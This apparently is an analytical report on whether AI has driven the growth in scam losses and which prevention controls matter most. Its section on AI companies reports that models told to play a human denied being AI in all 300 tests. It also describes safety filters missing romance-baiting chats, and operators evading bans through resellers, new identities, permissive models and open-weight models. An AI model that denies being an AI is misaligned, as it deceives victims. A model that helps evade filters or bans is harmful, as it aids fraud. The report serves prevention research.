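### Losses before and after ChatGPT

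The table gives annual losses reported to the FBI and the FTC, and UK Finance's totals for authorised fraud, in which victims make the payment themselves.

| Year | FBI | FTC | UK Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | About $3 billion | £421 million |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | Over $6 billion | £583 million |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | Nearly $9 billion | £485 million |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | Over $10 billion | £460 million |
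| 2024 | $16.6 billion | $12.5 billion | £484 million |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | $15.9 billion | £576 million |

(The FBI's complaint centre feeds the FTC's database, so the American columns overlap.)

ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Losses reported to the FBI grew by about 57% a year from 2020 to 2022, and by 27% a year over the next three years. In dollars, the average annual increase was similar in both periods, at $3.1 billion and then $3.5 billion. British losses were slightly lower in 2025 than in 2021.

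AI may still have contributed to the recent growth in losses. The pandemic moved much shopping and dating online, and losses might have levelled off afterwards without AI. But anyone who attributes the recent growth to AI has to explain why losses grew at least as fast before.

The number of victims is harder to track, because many people who report scams lost no money. The FTC says the number of reports it received was stable in 2024, but the share of people reporting a loss rose from 27% to 38%. That means roughly 40% more people lost money. Total losses rose by only 25%, so the average loss fell by about 11%. We would expect this if lower conversation costs led gangs to pursue less promising targets. Over the longer term, however, the FTC attributes the growth in losses largely to a sharp rise in the number of people losing $100,000 or more.

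### Did losses rise most where AI helps most?

AI saves the most labour in scams that need long written conversations, such as romance and investment scams. It should matter less when a caller frightens someone into paying within an hour. The FBI's figures for 2023 and 2025 allow a rough comparison:

| Type of fraud | Losses in 2023 | Losses in 2025 | Change in losses | Change in complaints | Change in average loss |
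|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $4.57 billion | $8.65 billion | +89% | +84% | +3% |
| Romance | $653 million | $929 million | +42% | +30% | +10% |
| Employment | $70 million | $363 million | +417% | +60% | +223% |
| Business email compromise | $2.95 billion | $3.05 billion | +3% | +15% | −10% |
| Tech support | $925 million | $2.13 billion | +131% | +27% | +81% |
| Government impersonation | $394 million | $798 million | +102% | +128% | −11% |

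Combined losses to investment, romance and employment scams, which rely heavily on written messages, rose by 88%. Losses to tech support and government impersonation scams, which the FBI associates with call centres, rose by 122%. Call centres can use AI too, for example to write scripts, but there is no obvious reason it would help them more than scammers who work mainly in writing. Losses to business email compromise hardly grew, although a model can easily write the emails.

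The growth in investment fraud came almost entirely from more complaints. This is equally consistent with AI letting gangs handle more victims and with gangs hiring more people.

Differences between countries are also hard to attribute to AI. British losses to scammers posing as police or bank staff fell by more than half between 2021 and 2025, while American losses to government impersonators doubled in two years. Criminals in both countries can use the same models and write in the same language.

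Even within the United States, figures for the same crime can differ. The FTC (2026) recorded a 17% rise in losses to government impersonators in 2025, from $789 million to $920 million, while the FBI recorded a 97% rise. A modest effect of AI would be impossible to detect in figures that differ this much.

### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI's report on 2025 was the first to count AI-related complaints separately, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. There were 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million.

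| Type of fraud | Share of complaints linked to AI | Share of losses linked to AI | Average loss, AI-linked | Average loss, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 6.0% | 7.3% | $145,000 | $119,000 |
| Romance | 2.7% | 2.0% | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Tech support | 1.2% | 0.9% | $34,000 | $45,000 |
| All complaints | 2.2% | 4.3% | $40,000 | $21,000 |

The bottom row shows that the average loss in AI-linked complaints is double the overall average. Much of that gap arises because investment scams, which cause unusually large losses, make up 19% of AI-linked complaints but only 7% of all complaints. In romance and tech support scams, AI-linked cases had lower losses than average.

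Even if all $893 million was lost because of AI, it would account for only about a fifth of the $4.3 billion rise in losses from 2024 to 2025. The true AI-linked total is probably higher, since victims who mistook a chatbot for a person wouldn't know to report that AI was used. But the $893 million may include some cases where the scammer didn't use AI, such as a fake investment advertised as an "AI trading bot".

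Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. The group multiplied the FBI's figure by about seven, the same factor it uses to adjust total losses for underreporting. AI's share of losses therefore stays at 4.3%, and the larger number adds no information about how often scammers use AI.

### Scams that paid AI vendors

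The most striking evidence for a large effect comes from Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing company. In *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, Burns Koven (2026) told a Senate committee that the company had compared scams whose wallets had paid AI vendors with scams that had no such visible payments. The vendors were mostly Chinese sellers on Telegram who offered face-swapping software, deepfakes and language models.

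| | Paid an AI vendor | No visible payment |
|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 |
| Median daily revenue | $4,838 | $518 |
| Average transfers received per day | 35.1 | 3.89 |

The widely repeated figure that AI makes scams 4.5 times as lucrative comes from the first row. Burns Koven takes the gap as a sign that AI lets scammers handle more victims and makes the larger scams more persuasive.

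But larger gangs may simply be more likely to buy AI tools. Suppose AI has no effect at all, and that 75 of 1,000 gangs are large and take $5 million each, while the other 925 take $500,000. If 30 of the large gangs and 20 of the small ones buy AI tools, the average revenues are:

Buyers: (30 × $5 million + 20 × $0.5 million) / 50 = $3.2 million

Others: (45 × $5 million + 905 × $0.5 million) / 950 = $713,000

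These invented numbers reproduce the published gap almost exactly. A large gang has more money for tools and more staff to use them. It also makes more payments, so Chainalysis has more chances to spot one that went to an AI vendor.

Burns Koven's other comparisons strongly suggest that this is happening. Scams that used phishing kits, which contain templates for fake websites, took 688 times as much money as regular scams. Those that bought social media accounts in bulk took 238 times as much. An account costs cents to verify. Buying a thousand of them can't make a small gang 238 times as rich, and a gang that needs that many is already large.

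The figures also provide little evidence that AI made the scams more persuasive. The AI buyers received more payments than the others, but the payments weren't noticeably bigger. Dividing daily revenue by daily transfers gives about $138 per transfer for the AI buyers and $133 for the others, though this is only a rough check because it divides a median by an average.

Misclassification also biases the comparison in the other direction. Scammers who pay for ChatGPT with a card are counted in the group with no visible AI purchase, which probably contains many AI users because compound workers commonly use ChatGPT. If AI does raise revenue, this would make the gap between the groups look smaller than it is.

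Chainalysis could run a better test with the data it has, because the public ledger dates every payment. It could compare the change in each gang's revenue after its first AI purchase with the change at gangs of the same size that bought no AI tools. This would remove the differences in size that make the current comparison hard to interpret. It still wouldn't be conclusive, since some gangs may buy the tools because they are already expanding.

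### What else moved the figures

Southeast Asia's scam compounds are one alternative explanation. Cryptocurrency investment fraud cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, 83% of all investment losses reported to the FBI. The FBI attributes these scams largely to criminal organisations in the region. More compounds with more workers would raise losses with or without AI, and raids should lower them, at least until the gangs open new compounds elsewhere.

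Cryptocurrency prices also affect losses. When bitcoin is rising, promises of quick profits sound more plausible, and stolen coins are worth more. British losses to investment scams fell from £172 million in 2021 to £108 million in 2023, then doubled to £221 million in 2025. Bitcoin crashed in 2022 and reached new records in 2024 and 2025. Language models improved throughout, so bitcoin's price fits the fall and later rise in losses better than improvements in AI do.

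Small changes in the share of victims who report fraud can also have a large effect on reported losses. The FTC cites research in which 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau. If that share rose to 6%, reported losses would rise by 25% even if there were no additional fraud. The FTC recorded an increase of about that size in 2025. The agency added 70 data sources that year, according to its *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026). The FBI began warning victims of cryptocurrency scams in January 2024, which may also have led some of them to file complaints.

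In Britain, refund rules introduced in October 2024 give victims a reason to report small losses. However, an independent review found that the country's anti-scam policies reduced fraud in their first year, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

Chainalysis also keeps raising its totals for past years. By January 2026, it had identified $14 billion in scam revenue for 2025 and expected the figure to pass $17 billion. Comparing a new year's first count with an older year's revised count therefore understates growth.

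### Evolution or a far larger industry

Jack Stubbs, OpenAI's lead scams investigator, calls the change "very much an evolution rather than a revolution" and says the scams are the same as ever, according to Fox News' *OpenAI fights back as scammers use tech to grab cash and data*. British banks similarly say in Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026) that fraud is becoming more sophisticated without changing fundamentally, and that it is growing roughly in line with the number of payments.

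The banks' feedback is anecdotal and concerns one type of payment. OpenAI can't see what scammers do with other companies' models, and it has a commercial interest in the milder view.

INTERPOL, the international police organisation, forecasts in its 2026 threat assessment that fraud will escalate significantly over the next three to five years, mainly because AI is widely available and the barriers to entry are low, according to Zawya's *Financial frauds cost global economy over $442bln in 2025*. INTERPOL (2026) also warns that AI agents can plan and carry out entire fraud campaigns, and that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. If that figure comes from Chainalysis, INTERPOL has presented a difference in revenue as a difference in profit, and a correlation as an effect of AI.

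The case for a far larger industry doesn't depend on that number, though. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* argues that gangs used to need a trained person for every long conversation, which limited how many victims they could work on at once, and that AI has removed this limit. Herley's threshold also suggests growth, because cheaper conversation makes many more people worth pursuing. Gressel and colleagues also expect gangs to automate the trust-building stage.

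It is too early to say that staffing no longer limits how many conversations a gang can hold, since the gang in Poipet was still advertising for people to chat in 2026. Phone numbers and bank accounts also limit how far a gang can expand. But the Chinese dating apps showed that software can hold thousands of conversations at once. Most of the gangs in the loss figures up to 2025 probably used AI as a writing aid, so those figures can't refute a forecast about what happens when gangs automate their conversations.

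The two views predict different things:

| What to measure | If AI brings evolution | If AI creates a far larger industry |
|---|---|---|
| Number of victims | Grows about as fast as online payments | Grows much faster |
| Average loss | Changes little | Falls, as gangs pursue people with less money |
| Scam workers | Gangs keep hiring people to chat | Revenue rises while staff numbers fall |
| Payments during Chinese New Year | Keep dropping | Drop less each year |

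The last row draws on a pattern that Burns Koven reports. Since about 2022, payments to romance-baiting scams have fallen noticeably during the seven-day Chinese New Year holiday, even after Chainalysis adjusts for trends and seasons. Gangs evidently still need people at work to bring in money. If software takes over the conversations, the dip should shrink, but it may not disappear while people still handle cash-out and laundering.

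British romance scams come closest to matching the second prediction so far. The number of cases rose from 3,270 in 2021 to 6,335 in 2025, while the average loss fell from about £9,400 to £6,200. Cheaper conversation should produce this pattern, but the new refund rules could also have produced it by encouraging people to report smaller losses.

Cryptocurrency scams moved in the opposite direction. Investment Executive reports that Chainalysis found the average loss rose from $782 in 2024 to $2,764 in 2025. Scammers took more than $12 billion in 2024, so even if the 2025 total reaches $17 billion, the number of losses must have fallen by about 60%. If gangs were using AI to reach as many people as possible, that number should have risen.

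The figures for 2026 will be more informative, because at least some operators had automated their conversations by then. They will still lag, since victims of romance and investment scams can take years to realise what happened. Police could get an answer sooner from the computers they seize in scam compounds. If those computers contain records of how many conversations each worker handled and how much money came in, both before and after the gang adopted AI, investigators could measure AI's effect without relying on victims to notice the fraud.

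## Where prevention spending would matter most

Prevention spending does the most good when it targets a stage that operators can't cheaply replace. To compare controls, we need to know which stage each one affects, how much it adds to operators' costs, whether operators can use AI to get around it, and whether the crime moves elsewhere.

The gang in the worked example gives a sense of scale. When cheap conversation leads it to pursue weaker replies, it has 25 victims instead of 20, and its profit is $151,000 instead of $85,000. If AI companies could shut this gang out completely, people would have to do the talking again and it would go back to 20 victims. No control on AI can do more than that here. If some other control cut the number of people the gang reached by 29%, it would have only about 18 victims, even with AI. (Meta measured a fall of up to 29% in scam advertisements after it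 began checking who its advertisers were.)

Controls on AI can do more against an operation that depends on AI. The Chinese dating apps, for example, might not have been worth running if people had needed to write all the messages.

### What AI companies can stop

Chatbot developers can add a safety filter that flags harmful messages. Gressel and colleagues tested three common filters on 250 week-long romance-baiting chats, and the filters correctly flagged none of them. One filter flagged 19% of the chats, but always for the wrong reason, such as labeling an affectionate joke as harassment.

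One of the three filters caught 98% of tax scams and 76% of e-commerce scams, which contain threats or talk about money. It missed romance-baiting because the chats stopped before the scammer asked for anything, so each message looked friendly. The other two filters mainly look for abusive language and missed every kind of scam, so their failure is weak evidence about romance-baiting in particular.

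An LLM wrote the test chats because the researchers couldn't ethically send real victims' conversations to outside companies. Three specialists in these scams reviewed 40% of the chats for realism. Real conversations might contain more clues, but a filter that checks one message at a time would still have difficulty detecting a scam in a month of small talk.

The researchers also instructed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to play a human, then asked them whether they were AI. The models stayed in the role in all 300 attempts. Newer models may behave differently, and a company could train its models to disclose that they are AI when asked. That would help suspicious victims, but only if the scammer used that company's model and nobody edited the reply.

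Gressel and colleagues recommend software that follows a whole conversation and looks for patterns such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of money. This is less effective against romance-baiting, because the AI company may see only the friendly part of the conversation before a person takes over. Reviewing all of a customer's activity is more promising. Anthropic couldn't see the dating apps' deception in any single exchange, but thousands of personas that follow the same sequence of conversational stages are easier to recognise as one operation.

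Once a company recognises an operation, it can ban the accounts. Musser estimates that getting around a ban costs $6.84 in labour, so it would take more than 9,000 bans to cancel the $66,000 that the gang in the example gains from AI. A ban that interrupts a promising conversation costs more, but an operator who expects bans can keep spare accounts.

Resellers make bans even less effective. The dating-app studio got access to Claude through Chinese resellers that rotated accounts, and it used other companies' models for images and for suggesting replies. A determined operator can also return quickly after a ban. In May 2026, in a case unrelated to fraud, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave biologists in unsupported countries access to its models. Anthropic reports that the operator was back within days and was using ordinary subscriptions under new identities within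 weeks. The platform also sent sensitive requests to a competitor's more permissive model.

An open-weight model removes even this inconvenience. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models, so the ban didn't affect it. A scam gang could do the same, using a leading model to write its software and an open-weight model to talk to victims.

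It may be more useful to target the companies that build AI into tools for many gangs. C4ADS examined a translation tool for scammers that combined four LLM-based services and covered over 100 languages. Another tool, which monitored workers, used more than 20 models from American, Chinese and French developers. Closing such a vendor's accounts with AI companies would affect all its customers at once. But a vendor that uses 20 models can easily replace one, so several AI companies would have to act together. They would also have to identify the vendor, and C4ADS found no registered company that matched the claims made about the translation tool.

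Sharing information can also let others act at a stage that is harder for the operator to replace. Anthropic gave Apple and Google details that identify the studio's apps and explained how the apps got through store review. If the stores remove the apps, the studio loses its way of reaching users, which hurts it more than losing access to one model. OpenAI says it publishes its cases for a similar reason, because operators seldom stay on one platform and may use several AI models. Sharing information is probably cheap compared with the losses it could prevent, but there are no published estimates of its costs and benefits.

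### Checking who buys the advertisements

Many platforms let anyone with an email address or phone number buy ads. An identity check makes it harder for a banned scammer to return and gives police a name to look for.

The identity check adds little to a scammer's cost per person reached unless the platform bans the account quickly. Suppose a scammer pays $100 for an identity, the top of the range that insiders reported. If the account reaches 20,000 people before a ban, the identity adds half a cent per person to the two cents that Reuters' test advertisements cost. If the ban comes after 1,000 people, the identity adds ten cents per person.

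Taiwan has gone furthest with advertiser checks. About 18% of Meta's advertising there used to break the company's rules against false advertising or banned products, according to internal Meta documents cited by Reuters. A 2023 law required checks on financial advertisers, but Meta asked for more time and then didn't satisfy the regulators, who then demanded checks on all advertisers and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad.

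Meta earns about $1.30 per thousand displays of a scam ad, so one fine in Taiwan, which has 23 million people, would wipe out the revenue from 138 million displays. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit there. Meta complied, and in 2025 Taiwan fined it only about $590,000, for four violations.

The effect looks very different depending on the measure:

| What changed | Period | Fall |
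|---|---|---|
| Scam ads in Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore | Immediately after the checks began | Up to 29% |
| High-risk financial ads that Taiwan's government detected | Peak week of 2024 to June 2026 | 99% (77,484 to 388 a week) |
| Ads impersonating someone | Peak week of 2024 to June 2026 | 98% (38,139 to 670 a week) |
| Fraud cases reported to Taiwan's police | August 2024 to July 2026 | 43% |
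| Losses reported to Taiwan's police | August 2024 to July 2026 | 71% |

The ad counts come from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, and the technology blog Kocpc (2026) reports the police figures. The ministry compares the worst week of 2024 with an average week in 2026, which exaggerates the fall. It also counts only the ads its scans detect, so the count may have fallen partly because scammers learned to make ads that the scans miss.

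The police figures are more encouraging, because they record harm to victims. If cases fell by 43% and losses by 71%, the average loss fell by almost half:

1 − 0.29 / 0.57 = 49%

A drop in investment scams, which cost victims the most, would produce this pattern. British losses to authorised fraud were rising for much of the same period, so the fall in Taiwan doesn't simply reflect a worldwide trend.

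However, the improvement can't be credited to advertiser checks alone. The 2024 anti-fraud act also placed duties on banks, telephone companies, cryptocurrency firms and online shops, according to *Taiwan*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie. The government built a website where people could report ads and an AI system to scan them. In December 2025, Taiwan's parliament also allowed the authorities to have suspicious bank and cryptocurrency accounts flagged, according to Focus Taiwan's *Legislative Yuan passes law amendments to increase fraud penalties* (2025). Nobody has separated the effects of these measures. Meta's 29% figure comes closest to measuring the effect of the checks alone, but it covers only the short term.

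Some of the fraud also moved abroad. Scammers often target several countries with one ad. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its software showed the ad more often in the other countries, and Meta recovered much of the lost revenue. According to a March 2025 document obtained by Reuters, the harm moved along with the revenue. If, hypothetically, 80% of the blocked displays moved to other countries, removing 1,000 scam displays in Taiwan would prevent only 200 worldwide.

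Checks in every country would prevent this. Meta estimated that they would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, which would have been $7.9 billion in 2024. It also cited an estimate that scam compounds cost consumers $63 billion a year. Even if the $2 billion were an annual cost, the checks would pay for themselves by preventing 3% of that damage. If we also count all the lost revenue as a cost to society, they would have to prevent 16%. That overstates the cost, since part of the lost revenue would come from scammers. But many compound scams don't start with an advertisement, so the checks might not prevent 16% of the damage.

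Meta's spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside more effective tools. Meta's data partly support him, since verified advertisers in Taiwan still produced half as much problematic advertising as unverified ones. Stone also said 70% of Meta's revenue now comes from advertisers it considers verified. Google says it has verified more than 90% of its advertisers, so checks on this scale are at least practical.

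Voluntary promises seem to achieve less. After negotiations in Hong Kong over an anti-scam charter, a Meta lobbyist told colleagues that the final text "does not introduce new commitments". In Japan, regulators were judging Meta by searching its public ad library for scams. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scam ads in the library, ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Stone said this removed the ads from the platform as well as from the search results. Still, a regulator who relies on popular searches will see more improvement than users do.

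Scammers can get around advertiser checks by using AI to help forge identity documents. A platform can make this harder by checking documents against official registers. Scammers could also pay real people to lend their names, as they already do with bank accounts, or reach victims by text message instead of ads.

### What happened when banks had to pay

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers who are tricked into making a transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. Banks may deduct up to £100 from the refund and can refuse a customer who was too careless. The rule doesn't cover transfers abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or most transfers between a customer's own accounts.

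A refund takes no money from the gang, so it helps only the victim unless the bank responds by stopping more fraud. Suppose a receiving bank's software estimates that a £5,000 payment has a 2% chance of being a scam. If the bank is liable for half, its expected loss is £50, so a check that costs £10 is worth making. Before the rule, the bank had much less reason to pay for one.

The Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced the rule, commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). ("APP" stands for authorised push payment, another name for a transfer the customer approves.) Losses to scams that took place in the rule's first year were 21% lower than in 2023, equivalent to £73 million a year. The evaluation also estimates the costs, which makes it unusually useful:

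| Effect of the rule | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Observed fall in fraud | +73 |
| Banks' extra spending on prevention, claims and paperwork | −44 to −56 |
| **Net benefit from these two** | **+17 to +29** |
| Likely fall in scams that victims hadn't yet reported | +18 |
| Rise in scams that send money abroad, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
| **Net benefit with everything included** | **−4 to +8** |

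The last line is close to zero, but it leaves out the distress victims avoided. Frontier Economics estimates about 34,800 fewer cases a year. It also argues that fraud would have grown without the rule, partly because of AI, which would make the true benefit larger.

It is hard to prove that the rule caused the fall, because it applied to every bank at once and left no comparison group. The best evidence comes from differences between firms. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52–94%, while the five that had received the least cut theirs by 23% at most. Firms with more fraud faced larger bills, so we would expect this pattern if the rule worked. But a firm with an unusually bad year tends to improve afterwards anyway, and it has more room to do so. Interviews with the firms support the view that the rule worked, and one firm said the industry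 had become more responsive "because we have to pay people out".

UK Finance (2026) doubts that fraud has fallen. In its response to the evaluation, it pointed out that authorised fraud rose by 19% in 2025 by its own count. UK Finance assigns a scam to the year the bank closed the claim, while Frontier Economics uses the date of the payment. Investment scams may take up to 18 months on average to be reported, so many of those counted in 2025 happened before the rule.

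The delay in reporting becomes a weaker explanation with time. Losses to authorised fraud rose by another 22% in the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Eighteen months earlier was the second half of 2024, when the rule began. Some of these claims must still be older than that, but if UK Finance's count of losses keeps rising in 2027, the delay can't be the main reason. The early fall would then have been temporary or limited to scams that victims notice quickly.

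Victims now get more of their money back. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that in the refund rule's first 18 months, banks refunded £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in scams the rule covered. That percentage excludes the 31% of claims that fell outside the rule. Frontier Economics, which counts most of the excluded losses, found that the refunded share rose from 54% to 65%.

There is little sign so far that refunds make customers careless or lead them to make false claims, as critics worry they will. Banks rejected about 3% of claims for carelessness and 0.5%, by value, as false. But only 24% of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025, so most had no reason to change their behaviour. Some banks also suspect more false claims than they can prove.

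The receiving bank's share of the cost may be the most important part of the rule as AI improves. A sending bank often has to rely on what the customer tells it, and a scammer can use an LLM to help prepare the customer's answers. The receiving bank can check the account's activity instead. If a student's account suddenly receives five large payments from strangers and forwards them within the hour, that activity looks abnormal however fluently anyone explains it.

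Scammers can go where the rule doesn't apply. Losses to scams that sent money abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after being fairly stable for years. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from an estimated £59 million to £153 million. Those losses were already growing before the rule, so displacement probably explains only part of the increase. Most stakeholders Frontier Economics consulted believe fraudsters are adjusting their tactics.

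### Banks and platforms on who should pay

British banks say they are paying for fraud that starts on other companies' services. According to UK Finance, 66% of authorised fraud cases in the first half of 2025 began on online platforms and 17% with telephone companies' services. It wants both industries to contribute to refunds. In its annual report, UK Finance also asks Ofcom, the communications regulator, to put the strongest duties on the largest platforms, and warns that "proportionality must not become a loophole". Innovate Finance, which represents financial technology firms, told Seers that technology companies should share the cost of refunds and verify sellers.

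Online platforms account for a larger share of cases than of losses (30%), because many of the scams that start there are small purchases. Calls and texts account for 12% of cases but 31% of losses, according to the regulator's data in the Frontier Economics report.

Meta responds that it already fights scammers who constantly find new ways around its defences. Stone told Reuters that "the job of chasing them down never ends" and that Meta has set targets for reducing scams worldwide. He denied that the company had tried to stall or weaken regulation.

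Meta could also have to pay up to $9.3 billion if it were held liable for users' losses in Europe and Britain, according to one internal analysis. Horwitz and Tham (2025) report that in May 2025 Meta's safety staff estimated that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States. Meta acknowledged in other internal documents that some competitors were better at keeping fraud out.

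A bank sees the payment but not the advertisement that led to it. The platform that ran the advertisement usually can't tell whether anyone paid, especially if the conversation moved to another app. It therefore makes sense for each to pay for the part of the fraud it could have prevented.

Sharing the cost of refunds might not change much, though. British banks refund about £211 million a year under the rule. If online platforms paid half of the refunds for the 30% of losses that start with them, their total bill would be

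£211 million × 0.30 × 0.5 = £32 million

This is about $42 million, while Meta alone had revenue of $164.5 billion in 2024. The money would help a small payment firm, but a company the size of Meta could pay it without changing its behaviour. Taiwan's fines changed Meta's behaviour because they threatened its whole profit in that market. A government that wants fewer scam ads should therefore focus more on the size of the penalty than on dividing the refunds fairly.

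Britain may have better evidence for this argument once the Payment Systems Regulator publishes data on which platforms fraudsters use to reach victims, which it plans to do at the end of 2026. Its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) also schedules a formal consultation on the refund policy for December.

### Can anyone cut off the money?

Cutting off a service that many gangs share can hurt all of them at once. This works best when there are few suppliers, new ones are slow to appear, and someone can refuse service. Card payments can meet these conditions. A website that sells counterfeit pills by card needs a bank to process the payments, and the card networks can penalise that bank.

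Bank transfers in Britain partly fit this description. Before the refund rule, the share of incoming money that came from scams was 25 to 40 times as high at the firms with the highest rates as at those with the lowest. Scammers evidently preferred certain firms, perhaps because it was easier to open accounts there. A regulator can start with those firms. But a few firms don't necessarily handle most of the stolen money, because a small firm with a high rate may account for only a small part of the total.

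Cryptocurrency has no equivalent of the card network in the middle of the chain. Anyone can create a wallet, and gangs replaced the laundering marketplaces that governments closed. But the issuer of a stablecoin can freeze it, and an exchange can refuse or delay a victim's purchase of cryptocurrency.

Cryptocurrency exchanges look like the better place to spend prevention money. They deal with the victim before the money is gone, are licensed in many countries and can't reappear under a new name the next day. Making them liable for a share of scam losses would give them the same reason to check payments that British banks now have. It would also close one of the two main gaps in the British rule. Cryptocurrency investment fraud cost victims in the United States $7.2 billion in 2025, and preventing 5% of that would save $360 million a year.

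Some scammers would switch to cash, gold or kiosks. Those methods are slower and usually require the victim to leave the house, which gives a shop assistant, bank clerk or relative another chance to step in. AI can't do much to change that. Honest customers would also face more delays, and nobody has yet estimated what those would cost.

### Influence operations

We have no equivalent of a loss figure for influence operations, so we can't weigh costs against benefits numerically. The four questions still help identify the useful controls.

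Operators lose more when a platform removes an account with a real following than when it removes a new fake one. A new account costs cents to verify, and an LLM can fill it with posts in minutes. The most-viewed "Fish Food" tweet appeared on an account with over 600,000 followers, and no model can regenerate that following. Removing fake accounts is the standard response, but if a platform has limited staff, a day spent investigating one account with a large following is probably worth more than a day spent deleting a thousand accounts that nobody reads.

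Checking new contributors takes editors little time and targets the route that has recently worked best. The Iranian operation "Bogus Bylines" placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented journalists. If every outlet had spent an hour checking each of the seven, the total would have been about 84 hours, less than an hour per article. Editors would also have to check honest new contributors, so the actual total would be higher.

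The check should rely on something the operator doesn't control. A photograph or a polished list of earlier articles is easy to fake with AI, and a video call may soon be. A call to the University of Bergen's switchboard, however, could have raised doubts about Dr Manuel Godsin, the "No Bell" author who claimed to have a doctorate from there. Operators could respond by moving to outlets that don't check, or by paying real journalists for the use of their names, but either would lose them readers or cost them money.

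Exposing a front organisation can disrupt its work if it depends on secrecy. Anthropic named the French agency and the Istanbul company behind two of its cases and published technical details that others can use to find their websites. A firm that sells covert campaigns needs clients who trust it to stay hidden, so publicity can damage its business. "Dark Clark" could also have lost the local researchers who didn't know whom they were working for. Exposure does little against a state broadcaster such as RT, because its state ties are already public.

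Outside groups can help expose influence operations. Anthropic first found the Russian operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner. A small grant to a group like this might achieve more than the same money spent on detecting AI-written text, because such groups can find out who pays the staff. But publicity can give an obscure operation its first real audience, so when most posts have had only a handful of views, it is often better to share the details privately with platforms and journalists than to issue a press release.

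### An order of priority

For fraud, the evidence suggests roughly this order:

| Priority | Control | Stage it hits | How AI helps the scammer get around it | Where the crime may go | Data on costs and benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Advertiser identity checks in all countries, with large fines | Delivery | Forged documents | Texts, calls, borrowed identities | Meta's cost estimate, no full study |
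| 2 | Liability for receiving banks, extended to transfers abroad and cryptocurrency exchanges | Cash-out and laundering | Coached victims, forged identities for new accounts | Cash, gold, kiosks | One British study of the existing rule |
| 3 | Information-sharing between AI companies, platforms, banks and app stores | Several | New accounts and open-weight models | Companies that don't take part | None |
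| 4 | Freezing stablecoins and closing marketplaces | Laundering | Little | New marketplaces and other coins | None |
| 5 | Bans by AI companies | Conversation | Resellers and open-weight models | Other models, human workers | None |
| 6 | Filters that read one message at a time | Conversation | Friendly messages pass anyway | Little need to move | None |

Advertiser checks come first because they stop scammers from reaching victims, which prevents distress as well as financial loss, and because most countries haven't tried them. Bank liability has better evidence behind it, but the British results suggest that repeating the same rule elsewhere might only just pay for itself. Extending the rule to exchanges and foreign transfers is a better use of the money, because losses have grown there. The top two are close, and a country whose scams mostly start with phone calls should reverse their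 order.

The order also depends on the kind of scam. Automated scams that take $70 at a time need many accounts to receive the money, so controls on receiving accounts should hurt them most. AI companies have the best chance of making operations unprofitable when they earn very little per conversation, like the dating apps. If such operations come to cause a large share of losses, bans and information-sharing should move up the list.

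The order in the table applies to additional spending on preventing scams. Bans and filters also have uses outside fraud, so their low position is not a reason for a company that already runs them to stop.

Some prevention spending should go to testing what works, and the tests need not be expensive. A bank could take incoming payments that its software finds mildly suspicious, hold a random half of them for a day, and compare losses between the two halves. Advertiser checks are harder to test this way. If Meta introduced them in half of its markets, scammers would move their blocked ads to the other half, making the checks look more effective than they were. The test would have to count scam ads worldwide before and after the checks began, using searches that Meta couldn't predict.
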